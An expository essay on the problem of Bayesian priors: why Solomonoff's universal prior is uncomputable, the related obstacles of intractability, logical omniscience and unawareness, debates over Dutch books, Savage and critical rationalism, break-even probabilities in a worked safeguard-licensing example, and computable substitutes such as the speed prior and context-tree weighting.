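# Choosing probabilities to act on when the ideal prior cannot be computed

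## What a prior is and why the ideal one cannot be computed

Bayesian decision theory is a method for choosing under uncertainty. A decision-maker lists the possibilities that matter, gives each one a probability, revises the probabilities as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the smallest average loss. The method is used in much of statistics, economics and philosophy. It requires probabilities to start from before the evidence arrives, but does not supply them. How to choose these starting probabilities, or priors, is an old question that philosophers call the problem of the priors.

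In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described the most general prior, a single set of starting probabilities for every pattern that a computer program can produce. No computer can calculate those probabilities. People still have to approve drugs, license power stations and insure ships, so they start from other priors, and their choice of prior sometimes determines the decision.

A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. A *prior* is the set of credences that a person or system holds before taking in a given body of evidence, and updating it on that evidence yields the *posterior*. Whether credences are a prior or a posterior depends on which evidence is in question. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of an urn with black and white balls in unknown proportion. Somebody who expects about half of each and then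 draws ten black balls in a row can equivalently be described as ten draws into one experiment or as starting a new one with a prior tilted towards black.

### Bayes' rule and the starting point

In an invented example, a licensing authority must decide whether to require a safeguard on a new deployment of a hazardous system. The safeguard costs 2 units and is certain to prevent an accident, which would cost 100 units. Thirty comparable deployments have had no accidents.

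Suppose the officials have two hypotheses. Either the design is sound, and one deployment in 1,000 ends in an accident, or it is flawed, and one in 20 does. Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior. P(E | H), the *likelihood*, is the probability of the evidence if H is true. P(E) is the probability of the evidence averaged over all the hypotheses, each weighted by its prior. Thirty deployments in a row without an accident have probability 0.95³⁰, or 0.215, if the design is flawed, and 0.999³⁰, or 0.970, if it is sound.

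One official starts at 50% for "flawed". Her posterior is 0.5 × 0.215 / (0.5 × 0.215 + 0.5 × 0.970), or 18%. The chance of an accident in the next deployment is then 0.18 × 0.05 + 0.82 × 0.001, or about 1%. To decide, she needs the *expected loss* of each option, which is the sum of the loss in each outcome multiplied by its probability. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) gives the rule as choosing, after seeing data x, the action a that minimizes Σ L(a, b) × ρ(b | x), where the sum runs over the outcomes b, L is the loss and ρ is the probability. Without the safeguard the expected loss is about 1, and with it the loss is 2, so she licenses the deployment without it.

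Her colleague has watched other designs from the same maker go wrong, so he starts at 80%. He uses the same thirty deployments and the same likelihoods.

| Prior for "flawed" | Deployments without accident | Posterior for "flawed" | Chance of accident next time | Expected loss without safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 18% | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 30 | 47% | 2.4% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 300 | under 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
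| 80% | 300 | under 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.1 |

He requires the safeguard. Both did the arithmetic correctly, and the evidence moved them in the same direction, but they reached opposite decisions because they started with different priors. After 300 clean deployments, they would agree. Rathmanner and Hutter note that initial beliefs stop mattering over a long enough period, but that in realistic cases they still matter and should be chosen sensibly. This is a particular problem for rare disasters, because authorities usually have to decide long before the 300th deployment.

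*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes an establishment view among Bayesians, on which nobody can tell the two officials which of them started in the right place. On this view, rationality requires credences to fit together and to change by Bayes' rule, but it doesn't constrain where they begin. Every prior embodies assumptions that serve well in some circumstances and badly in others. Machine learning has a version of this lesson called "no free lunch", which is that a learning method that does well on some problems does correspondingly worse on others.

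People who call ideal Bayesian reasoning impossible may have any of four obstacles in mind. Uncomputability means that a probability has an exact definition but no procedure can calculate its value. Intractability means that a procedure exists but takes far too long. Logical omniscience is knowledge of every logical consequence of one's beliefs, which consistency can require. Unawareness means that the reasoner has never thought of the possibility that turns out to matter. The obstacle to Solomonoff's prior is uncomputability in this strict sense, and the other three are separate problems. The distinction matters in practice because the obstacles have different remedies. For example, a faster computer can help with intractability but not with unawareness.

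### Uncomputability

Solomonoff wanted a prior that would work for any prediction problem. In his setting, the observations are encoded as a string of 0s and 1s, and the task is to predict the next bit. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) traces the idea to two old maxims: Epicurus' advice to keep every explanation that fits the data, and Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Solomonoff's prior follows both by keeping every explanation that a program can express and giving shorter programs more weight.

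Their example is a string of one hundred 1s. A fair coin would produce it with probability 2^(−100), about 10^(−30), the same as any other string of that length. Yet hardly anyone who saw it would still believe that it came from a fair coin. A program of a few characters, "print 1 forever", accounts for the whole string.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, sets out the definition as follows. Fix a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program; it reads the program bit by bit and cannot take back what it has printed. For a data string x, collect the *minimal* programs that make U print something beginning with x. A program is minimal if it would no longer do so with any bits cut off its end. Then

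M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over all those minimal programs p, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Since 2^(−ℓ) is the chance that ℓ tosses of a fair coin spell out one particular program of that length, M(x) is the chance that a computer fed with random bits begins by printing x. A 20-bit program contributes 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one. To predict, divide: the probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x). (Some random programs stall and print nothing more, so the values for the two continuations can add up to slightly less than M(x). Rescaling repairs this.)

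If the data come from any process that a computer could simulate, including chance processes, then with probability 1 the predictions converge quickly to the true probabilities. Hutter and colleagues show that the expected sum of the squared errors over an unlimited future is at most K × ln 2 / 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the process. For a process with a 100-bit description, that is about 35. Rathmanner and Hutter's view that the resulting prior is completely objective seems too strong, because the definition depends on U. Neth points out that on a sufficiently contrived computer, "ten zeros, then ones" has a shorter program than "zeros for ever". Each universal computer therefore has its own Solomonoff prior. The predictions from these priors almost surely converge in the long run, but the priors can give different probabilities for the eleventh bit,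 so our two officials could still disagree when data are scarce.

A number is *computable* if a procedure that always finishes can calculate it to any required accuracy. π is computable, but M(x) is not, because of the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Hutter and colleagues explain that calculating a related version of the prior, which counts only the programs that print x and then stop, would require knowing which programs stop. Calculating M(x) would require knowing which programs ever print x, which is no easier. A program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may be stuck in a loop or one step from printing x.

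*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−ℓ) to a running total whenever an ℓ-bit program finishes printing x. The total never falls, and it gets as close to M(x) as you like, but nobody can tell how close it has got. Suppose the total is 0.001 after a month, and a single 12-bit program is still running. That program will add 0.00024, nearly a quarter of the total so far, if it ever prints x, and nothing otherwise.

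Predictions are even harder to approximate, because each one is a ratio of two such totals. Suppose programs that go on to print a 1 account for 0.0006 of the 0.001. The estimated probability that the next bit is 1 is then 60%. If the straggler prints x followed by 0, the estimate drops to 48%, and if it prints x followed by 1, the estimate rises to 68%. The current ratio is therefore not even a lower bound. Leike and Hutter prove that no procedure can approach the predictive probabilities steadily from below.

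No procedure can compute M(x), even one that avoids running programs. Leike and Hutter prove this in a few lines. If such a procedure existed, we could use it to build a sequence one bit at a time, always choosing a next bit to which M gives a probability of at most one half. After t bits, M of the sequence would be at most 2^(−t). But this construction is itself a program, say 500 bits long. Since it prints the sequence, M of the sequence can never fall below 2^(−500), which contradicts the first bound at bit 501.

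In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg's general version is that no computable prediction method can converge on every computable sequence, because for any such method one can construct a computable sequence that defeats it. Any other formula that did the same job as Solomonoff's would therefore also be uncomputable. Anyone who wants a prior they can calculate has to give up on some patterns in advance, and computable approximations differ in which ones they give up.

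### Intractability

Most probability models that people use can be computed in principle. The licensing example took a few multiplications, but real cases have more parts. The authority might break the accident down into yes-or-no factors, such as whether the operator has had training, whether the alarm works, and whether the pump is of the older type. Thirty such factors have about a billion combinations, and a hundred have about 10^30, each with its own probability.

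A *Bayesian network* makes a prior over many factors manageable to write down. It is a diagram with a node for each factor and an arrow for each direct influence, and the modeller has to state only how probable each factor is given the factors that point to it. Computing answers from the network is harder than drawing it. To find how probable an accident is given that the alarm has just gone off, for example, the authority has to sum over the possible values of every factor it has not observed.

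Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in such networks is *NP-hard*. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed proof of "yes" can be checked quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, though nobody has proved that none does.

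Computing a probability in a network can be as hard as a standard hard problem in NP, which is to decide whether any setting of the many true-or-false variables in a long logical formula makes the formula true. For any such formula, we can build a network in which a coin toss sets each variable and the last node is true exactly when the formula is. The last node then has a probability above zero of being true if and only if some setting works, so anyone who could always compute that probability quickly could also solve the logical problem quickly.

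Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that even approximating a conditional probability to within a guaranteed error is NP-hard in general. This holds for any error bound smaller than 0.5, and always answering "0.5" already guarantees an error of at most 0.5. A Princeton University post, *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, mentions the alternative of sampling from the posterior instead of calculating with it. Under reasonable assumptions, some distributions are quick to sample from even though nobody can calculate their probabilities efficiently.

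These results all concern the worst case. They almost certainly rule out a method that is fast on every network, but many networks are easy. If the diagram has no loops, even ignoring the direction of the arrows, and no node has more than a few incoming arrows, a standard algorithm finds exact answers in a time that grows only modestly with the number of nodes. Sparse diagrams are generally easier than dense ones. Intractability is therefore a matter of degree, and the usual engineering remedies apply: more computing time, a simpler model, or an estimate that is usually good but has no guarantee.

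### Logical omniscience

Credences that obey the axioms of probability must assign 1 to any statement that follows logically from what one is certain of, and 0 to any statement that contradicts it. For example, mathematics alone determines whether the 10^100th decimal of π is a 7, so the coherent credence in that claim is 1 or 0, but nobody knows which. A credence of one in ten seems sensible, and anyone offered twenty to one on the 7 would do well to take the bet, but that credence is incoherent.

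The same is true of an unproved mathematical conjecture. Its credence must be 1 if it follows from the axioms and 0 if they refute it, even before anyone has found a proof. An authority that holds the complete source code of a plant's control program faces the same problem, because whether the program crashes within a million steps on a given input is a logical consequence of the code. An engineer who has read the code may reasonably put the chance of a crash at 3%, but the rules of probability require 0 or 1.

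The British statistician I. J. Good allowed probabilities to change through thinking alone, with no new observation. Ian Hacking, in "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967), wanted to hold people only to the logical truths they know. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that full consistency would require perfect logical updating at every instant, which is unrealistic for human beings, but they keep it as a standard to strive for.

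This difficulty arises even for questions whose answers are computable. Omniscience about all of arithmetic would be uncomputable, because no procedure can separate all its theorems from other statements. But the digit of π and the million-step run of the control program are both computable, and the engineer is uncertain only because nobody has yet carried out the deduction. More accident records from other plants or a better prior over accident rates would not supply that deduction. Running the program would, but only for that one input. For unproved claims in general, a computable scheme called logical induction assigns credences and improves them over time.

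### Unawareness

Bayes' rule moves probability among the hypotheses already under consideration but cannot add a new one. Rathmanner and Hutter state that these hypotheses must include the correct one. They give the example of a man on his way to work who sees an apartment block surrounded by police cars and an ambulance, and thinks of a break-in, a murder or a drug bust. Suppose a crew is actually shooting a film there. If that possibility never occurred to him, he has given it zero probability, and each thing he notices (no broken window, oddly calm policemen) will only shift his belief from one wrong explanation to another.

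*Unawareness* means not having thought of some possible outcomes at all, as opposed to being unsure how likely they are. The two officials in the licensing example are unsure whether the design is flawed. They would be unaware if the real danger were something that neither hypothesis covers. For instance, the thirty deployments might have run safely because the same retired engineer looked after all of them, and he will not be there for the next one. The officials could still complete their calculation, and the result would not show that they had missed this possibility.

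One way to allow for hypotheses missing from the list is to add "something else" with a probability of, say, 5%. But updating that 5% with Bayes' rule requires knowing how probable the evidence would be if "something else" were true. Until someone specifies what "something else" is, we can only guess how probable it makes thirty accident-free deployments, and therefore whether they should raise or lower the 5%.

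Solomonoff's prior partly solves the problem of unawareness because it includes every computable hypothesis, but that completeness also makes it impossible to compute. People working with a short list of hypotheses can look for missing ones by studying records of past accidents in other industries, asking outsiders who have seen different failures, or trying the system on a small scale and watching for surprises. These methods can add hypotheses to the list but cannot show that it is complete. Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about whether someone who knows their list is incomplete should still act on a single probability.

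## Deciding whether the decision needs a number

A single choice reveals far less about a person's beliefs than a full set of probabilities would, and some decisions don't need even that much. The many Bayesians who think there is no alternative to acting on a probability are therefore only partly right. They argue that anyone who acts under uncertainty treats some outcomes as likelier than others, whether or not they write down a figure, so they might as well write it down and let other people check it.

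### From a choice to a probability

In the licensing example, the two options have these losses:

| | Deployment would have an accident if unprotected | Deployment would be safe anyway |
|---|---|---|
| With the safeguard | 2 | 2 |
| Without the safeguard | 100 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the unprotected deployment would have an accident. Going without the safeguard has an expected loss of 100p, and using it has a loss of 2 whatever happens. The two options have the same expected loss when p is 2%, which is called the *break-even probability*. The authority should require the safeguard if p is above 2%, but not if it is below.

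A safeguard that costs c and fully averts a loss of L breaks even when the probability of an accident is c/L. If it stops only a fraction r of accidents, the break-even probability is c/(rL). For example, if c/L is 2%, a safeguard that stops half of accidents is worth buying only if the probability of an accident is above 4%.

The officials might decline to estimate p because thirty deployments are too few to go on. That would be reasonable, but they would still have to decide whether the operator's licence should require the safeguard. Issuing the licence without that requirement is exactly what they would have done if they had put p below 2%.

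Still, an onlooker can infer from their choice only whether they put p above or below the break-even probability. An official who puts p at 0.001% and one who puts it at 1.9% will both leave the safeguard out. The break-even probability also depends on the losses. Someone who requires the safeguard may put p at only 1% but think an accident would shut down the whole industry, which would raise the loss to 300 and lower the break-even probability to 0.67%. The choice alone therefore doesn't show whether someone thinks accidents are more likely or thinks they would be worse.

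### Sure losses and consistent preferences

Two formal arguments are meant to derive a full set of probabilities from a person's choices. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the first, a betting argument, in the 1920s and 1930s. Suppose one ticket pays 100 if it rains tomorrow, and another pays 100 if it doesn't. A woman has a credence of 60% in rain and also 60% in no rain. If she pays what she thinks each ticket is worth, she spends 60 on each. Exactly one of them will pay 100, so she loses 20 whether or not it rains. If both credences were 40%, she would also lose 20, because a bookmaker could buy both tickets from her for 80 and collect 100. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*.

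The same method works against other violations of the probability axioms. Suppose an accident could start in the pump or in the valve, but not in both. An official assigns a credence of 1% to each, but 3% to "pump or valve". A bookmaker sells her the combined ticket for 3 and buys the two separate tickets from her for 1 each. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so she loses 1.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, if someone's betting prices break the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees them a loss. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey the axioms. De Finetti called credences safe from such losses *coherent*.

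One reply is that she can refuse to bet. The philosopher Alan Hájek has another, which he calls the Czech book. The woman with 60% and 60% could also *sell* both tickets for 120 and pay out 100, for a certain gain of 20. If the threat of a sure loss is a reason to be coherent, the prospect of a sure gain looks like a reason not to be. Hájek repairs the argument for coherence by supposing that people accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones, so a coherent person would take the 20 too.

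It seems better to treat the lost money as a symptom of inconsistent valuation. The two rain tickets together are certain to pay 100, but the woman prices them at 120. She has valued the same thing in two ways, which is a mistake even if no bookmaker ever exploits it. Ramsey moved towards this reading in his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*. He had first treated subjective probability as a matter of psychology, and now treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by probability).

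Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem does not involve a bookmaker. Savage starts with possible states of the world and with acts, each of which leads to some consequence in every state. He then asks what conditions a person's preferences between acts must meet to count as consistent. She must be able to rank any two acts, and her rankings must not be circular. She must also obey the *sure-thing principle*. For example, if she would require the safeguard if she learned the design was flawed, and would also require it if she learned the design was sound, then she should require it without knowing which.

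Her probabilities can be inferred from her preferences between bets. Suppose she can choose to win a prize either if the unprotected deployment has an accident or if a blind draw from an urn of 100 balls, two of them red, produces a red one. If she prefers the urn, she is treating an accident as less than 2% likely. Changing the number of red balls until she is indifferent gives her probability of an accident. Savage's own proof divides the possibilities into ever finer events, such as long runs of coin tosses, and doesn't assume that anyone knows their probabilities beforehand. As Gaifman and Liu (2015) summarise the result in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, her preferences between acts follow the acts' expected utilities, with numerical utilities for the consequences and uniquely determined probabilities for the states.

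### Consistent but wrong

Neither argument helps us choose which credences to hold. The two officials are both coherent, and a third who put the chance of an accident at 90%, against all the evidence, could be coherent too. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, describes a roulette player who feels lucky and bets on a consistent set of probabilities that differ from the wheel's actual frequencies. She violates none of Savage's axioms. Binmore also points out that consistency isn't the only thing that matters. Physicists know that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other where they overlap, but keep both because each predicts accurately in its own domain.

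The probabilities in Savage's theorem also need not be anyone's beliefs, because he proved only that a consistent person behaves *as though* maximising expected utility. Suppose a statute orders officials to require every safeguard that costs less than 5. They will require the safeguard on the new deployment, and an onlooker could describe them as acting on a p above 2%, even if none of them has thought about p.

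The betting argument also runs into the problem of logical omniscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a sensible credence of 50% in an unproved formula leaves its holder open to a sure loss if the formula is a logical truth. No human or computer can be coherent about everything, so coherence can't be a condition for being a reasonable decision-maker. But checking a few related numbers for coherence takes almost no effort, and an authority that finds it has given "pump or valve" 3% should redo the sum.

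Savage used his theory in roughly this spirit. When the economist Maurice Allais got him to make inconsistent choices in Paris, he changed his answers until they agreed. Binmore argues that Savage thought people arrived at priors in the same way, by starting with gut feelings, working out what they would believe if various things happened, and revising whatever didn't fit. This works only if they can consider every contingency in advance, which is why Savage said it would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside what he called a *small world*. He explained the term with two proverbs, which *Making decisions in large worlds*, also by Binmore, repeats: you can always look before you leap in a small world, but you have to cross some bridges when you come to them in a large one.

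A casino is a small world, but the licensing decision is one only if "sound" and "flawed" cover everything that matters, and nobody can be sure that they do. So the formal arguments show, at best, what the authority's probabilities must be like if it has any, not that it must have them.

### Probabilities for events that happen only once

The practical case for numbers is stronger, in my opinion, than the formal one.

 

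*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a 2024 essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, makes that case. Alexander is answering people who accept that drawing a particular ball from an urn has a probability but think that "humans will land on Mars before 2050" has none, because nobody can repeat the next few decades and count how often it happens.

His first argument is that words are too coarse to express some differences in probability. Everyone allows an expert to call a Mars landing unlikely. But reaching Pluto by 2050 and reaching the Andromeda galaxy are both "very unlikely", and they aren't equally so. Percentages can express the difference without anyone having to agree on what "very" means. The licensing officials need that precision because 1% and 3% lead to opposite decisions, and most people would call both "very unlikely".

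A common complaint is that giving a number implies more knowledge than its author has. Alexander replies that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much anyone knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of heads, and so does a coin you know is biased if you don't know which way. You can ask the author how much evidence supports a figure, but figures often circulate without their authors. The amount of evidence also matters to anyone who could wait and learn more, since a 1% estimate based on ten thousand deployments will hardly change after another thirty, while one based on a hunch may change a lot.

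His third argument concerns track records. Samotsvety is a team that wins forecasting contests. When they give events a 17% chance, Alexander writes, about 17% of those events happen. An oil trader who used their numbers would do better over time than one who picked numbers at random. If someone insists on metaphysical grounds that these figures aren't really probabilities, he offers to call them "shmrobabilities" and use them the same way. But random picks are easy to beat. A fairer test would compare the trader using Samotsvety's numbers with a trading firm whose staff argue each question out in words and never write a number down, and Alexander doesn't provide that comparison.

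### The critical rationalist objection

Critical rationalists, who follow the philosopher Karl Popper, think knowledge grows when people make guesses and then find the mistakes in them. Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher who works on Bayesian methods, applies this to decisions in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*. He discusses Alexander's example of a US president who learns that a flying saucer will land within a day. The president has no model of such events, but would probably alert the military and not the banana plantations. Alexander thinks this choice "implies a probability judgment".

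Masrani denies that the president needs a number to decide. He says the president thinks of some options, looks for objections to each, asks advisers for more, and continues until one option is left. The president immediately rejects alerting the plantations, for example, because it would accomplish nothing. Calculating expected losses is one way to criticise an option, and it works well when the outcomes are well defined and there are many trials, as in a video game. In other cases, he thinks the choice should rest on other criticisms.

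A Bayesian can answer that the objection to alerting the plantations is itself a judgment of likelihood, since it would be a poor objection if the visitors were likely to want bananas. The licensing case is even harder for Masrani. One critic objects that the safeguard wastes money because accidents are rare, and another that leaving it out risks a disaster. Both objections are fair, and to choose between them the officials have to ask how rare accidents are, so they still need a figure like the 2%. When several options survive, Masrani advises continuing until only one does, but licences have deadlines, so the officials may have to decide before then.

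His best reply is that the officials have considered only two options when they could have thought of a third. A friend once asked him whether to quit his job, and they discussed part-time work and a leave of absence instead of weighing quitting against staying. The authority could likewise license the deployment at reduced power for a year. Calculating with a fixed table of options will never produce this good advice, but a Bayesian can also follow it by adding a row to the table.

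In *The Credence Assumption*, Masrani also objects that the sure-loss argument applies only to people who already grant that every belief has a number attached. He says the same of a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox. Cox assumed that a degree of belief is a single real number, that belief in "not P" depends only on belief in P, and that belief in "P and Q" depends only on belief in Q and belief in P given Q. With some technical conditions, these assumptions imply that degrees of belief obey the rules of probability, up to a change of scale. Masrani declines the first assumption, as he is entitled to. Savage's theorem avoids this objection because it starts from preferences, but it has a similar requirement, that a person can rank any two acts. An official who can't say whether she would rather bet on the accident or on the two red balls doesn't meet it. Many people also break the sure-thing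 principle when some of the probabilities are unknown, as in the choices that Daniel Ellsberg described.

The two sides disagree most sharply about probabilities that aren't based on data. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord starts from an expert view that AI systems have about a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines replying, as another expert, that the chance is 0.00001%. He thinks both figures are appeals to authority, because neither comes with anything the other side could correct. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object on related grounds to using AI risk estimates in policy. Alexander answers that quoting an expert's probability is like saying that climatologists believe in global warming. It isn't an argument, but the listener learns from it that arguments exist and that they convinced someone who knows the field.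 This seems right when experts broadly agree, but when they are as far apart as Ord and Masrani's imaginary expert, somebody has to read the arguments.

Masrani isn't persuaded by forecasters' track records either. Alexander published the results of his own predictions for 2019, and 31 of the 37 he had made at 80% came true. Masrani considers this a fact about Alexander that a pub quiz could have established without a year's wait, and argues that there is nothing to measure about the next ten years because they will happen only once. But a client who buys forecasts mostly wants to know about the forecaster. If about 80% of her past predictions at 80% came true, the client can use her 80% on similar questions. Her record is less useful for very different questions, because success on next year's elections is thin evidence about events fifty years away.

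Masrani allows forecasts of events such as volcanic eruptions, which will presumably happen whether or not we learn more about them, so their past frequency is a fair guide. He rules out probabilities for anything that depends on future knowledge, such as Malthus's prediction of mass starvation or the arrival of superintelligent AI, because nobody can know today what people will discover later. This goes too far as a general rule. Patent offices forecast how many applications they will receive next year without knowing what any of the inventions will be, but they can't put a sensible probability on a particular invention that nobody has yet described.

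Explanatory theories raise a further difficulty. The physicist David Deutsch, whom Masrani quotes at length, thinks people don't choose between theories by weighing evidence. He says scientists usually struggle to find even one good explanation, and once they have it, they drop its rivals because they have refuted them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects to Bayesianism on similar grounds, though he doesn't accept all of critical rationalism. He argues that Bayesians give credences to statements that are either true or false, but much of what people know consists of models that are partly true. Newton's mechanics is strictly false, and general relativity probably is too, since it conflicts with quantum mechanics. Giving each a credence near zero would not show that both are very good models and that general relativity is the better one.

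Ngo also objects that most of the work in science goes into building models, and Bayes' rule offers almost no help with that. One *bit* of evidence rules out half the possibilities, so if every physics doctorate had contributed even one bit towards a theory of quantum gravity, physicists would have found it long ago. He therefore sees Bayesianism as a special case, suited to problems where people have already built all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is exactly true.

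Bayesians have a good answer to the point about partial truth, which is to assign credences to statements that are clearly true or false. If someone says that a shop is 500 metres away, they may be off by some number of metres, but "between 450 and 550 metres" is either true or false. Similarly, the officials need a credence in the clear statement that an unprotected deployment would have an accident, not in their engineering model as a whole. The point about building models still stands. It is the problem of unawareness again, because choosing probabilities more carefully doesn't help if the list of possibilities omits the real danger.

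### Finding the break-even probability first

Someone with a decision to make can put off settling much of this dispute. The authority can begin by looking for better options, as Masrani recommends, and then check whether one of them is better in every outcome. If the insurer offers to cut the operator's premium by 3 for fitting a safeguard that costs 2, the authority should require the safeguard, and it can decide this without estimating any probabilities.

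For this check to work, the columns of the table must be things that the choice doesn't influence, which is why the first column above is about what would happen to an *unprotected* deployment. If the columns were "accident" and "no accident" instead, the operator would seem better off skipping the safeguard in both cases, because that saves the 2. That reasoning, which would also rule out wearing a seat belt, ignores the safeguard's effect on whether an accident happens.

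If no option is best at every probability, the next step is to calculate the break-even probability, which requires only the losses, and check whether serious estimates fall on both sides of it. An estimate can fairly be called serious if someone who knows the field would still defend it after hearing the objections. Mere possibility is too weak a standard, since almost anything is possible.

The two officials agree that the chance of an accident is 0.1% if the design is sound and 5% if it is flawed. Whatever their priors, their estimates must fall between those two figures. If the safeguard cost less than 0.1, both would require it, and if it cost more than 5, neither would. They could then leave their disagreement about the design unsettled. (They would still have to ask whether the truth could lie outside the range altogether, as it might if the retired engineer had been keeping the earlier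 deployments safe.)

At a price of 2 they do need a number, because her 1.0% and his 2.4% lie on opposite sides of the break-even probability, 2%. The record alone can't show which side is right, since thirty deployments would pass without an accident about 55% of the time even if the true chance were exactly 2%. But the number doesn't have to be precise. By Bayes' rule, the estimate reaches 2% when the prior for "flawed" is about 74%. They can therefore ask whether, before the thirty deployments, there was reason to be at least 74% confident that the design was flawed, rather than argue over whether 50% or 80% is correct. That question is much easier to put to an engineer who knows the manufacturer.

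The same figures limit how much effort is worth putting into the answer. Suppose a laboratory test could establish for certain whether the design is flawed. The authority would pay 2 for the safeguard if the design was flawed, and otherwise go without it and accept an expected loss of 0.1. The test would lower the expected loss from about 1.0 to 0.4 by the first official's probabilities, and from 2.0 to 1.0 by her colleague's. Neither should therefore pay more than about 1 for even a perfect test if the design is to be deployed only once. If the same design is going into five hundred plants, the test could be worth several hundred.

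## Using computable substitutes for the ideal prior

The officials still need a prior for "flawed", and they can't use Solomonoff's because nobody can compute it. Its defenders answer that people can approximate it. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that it could serve as a "gold standard" for methods that computers can run. Following this advice usually requires altering the prior until a computer can finish the calculation.

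### Cutting the program search short

The most direct change is to add a time limit. Neth describes a version that stops searching after a fixed time and uses the shortest program it has found that prints the data. Its answer approaches the ideal one as the time limit increases. Longer data needs a longer limit, because a program can't print two thousand bits in a thousand steps. The work also grows very quickly with program length, since there are more than a trillion programs of 40 bits and each extra bit doubles the number.

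In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed penalising slow programs instead of cutting them off. In a simple version of his *speed prior*, a program of ℓ bits that takes t steps to print x gets the weight 2^(−ℓ)/t, so doubling the running time halves the weight. Schmidhuber's own formula penalises length more heavily. The time penalty makes the prior computable. A program still running after a billion steps can add at most a billionth of its weight under Solomonoff's prior, 2^(−ℓ). Those weights sum to no more than 1, so all the unfinished programs together can add at most one billionth. The error therefore has a known limit, which shrinks as the calculation runs. Using this prior means assuming that fast processes are more likely than slow ones to have produced the data.

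Joel Veness and colleagues instead restricted the hypotheses, in a 2011 program that learned simple games such as noughts and crosses. They used *context-tree weighting*, in which the probability of the next bit can depend only on the last few bits. Each hypothesis is a tree that specifies which recent bits matter. If those bits have had a particular set of values *n* times, and a 1 came next *a* of those times, the estimated probability of a 1 is (*a* + ½)/(*n* + 1). The method averages over all trees up to a chosen depth and gives simpler trees more weight. There are 458,330 trees of depth 5 or less, but a shortcut finds the average with a few operations per bit.

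This speed comes from having a short memory. A short program can print the sequence that has a 1 at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0s everywhere else. But a context tree that uses only the previous 20 bits cannot predict where the later 1s fall, because the same twenty 0s come before each of them and before most of the 0s.

### Approximation from below and convergence in the limit

Another option is to keep Solomonoff's prior, run the calculation for as long as is practical, and use the latest estimate. How good that estimate is depends on which version of the prior one wants. Some quantities, like M(x), can be approximated *from below*, so every estimate is a lower bound. Others, like the predictions, are only *limit computable*: the estimates eventually get as close as you like to the right value, but may rise and fall on the way. Leike and Hutter classify the versions as follows.

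| Version | Can a procedure approach it from below? | Can a procedure converge to it? |
|---|---|---|
| M(x), the prior probability of a string | Yes | Yes |
| M(x1)/M(x), the prediction for the next bit | No | Yes |
| M rescaled so that the two continuations add up properly | No | Yes |
| M without the programs that print only finitely many bits | Not on some universal computers | Not on some universal computers |

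The third row shows that M loses its guaranteed minimum when it is rescaled into a proper probability distribution. The last row is the worst because leaving out the programs that eventually stop printing requires knowing which ones they are, and even a program that has printed a billion bits may never print another.

An official who must decide on Friday can get a number from any of the first three versions, but she can't find out how far it is from the truth.

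Choosing an action is harder still. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, study an ideal agent that maximises expected reward under a prior like Solomonoff's. They show that, with an unlimited future and the standard definition of expected reward, no procedure converges to this agent's choices, at least when the prior is defined using certain universal computers. This is partly because, when two actions are equally good, the estimates may keep switching which one is ahead for ever. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem. If the definition of expected reward is also changed, some procedure converges to such an agent's choices, but nobody can tell when it has reached them.

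### Neth's dilemma

Two common objections to Solomonoff's prior are that it depends on the choice of universal computer and that nobody can compute it. Defenders usually reply that all versions of the prior converge as data accumulate, and that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that nobody can use both replies, because the approximations don't always converge.

The versions converge because universal computers can simulate one another. Suppose computer A can run B's programs with a 1,000-bit translator. Putting the translator in front of a program makes it 1,000 bits longer, so A's prior for any string is at least 2^(−1,000) times B's. Because this factor is above zero and a similar bound holds in the other direction, the two priors assign probability zero to the same events. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that any two distributions with this property almost surely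 converge when they are updated on the same data.

Convergence may take a very long time. In the worst case, overcoming a factor of 2^(−1,000) takes about 1,000 bits of evidence. Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a bad enough choice of computer makes the bound on prediction errors as large as you like. Young also proves that an average over all universal computers is the Solomonoff prior of some other universal computer, so averaging only replaces the arbitrary choice of computer with an arbitrary choice of weights.

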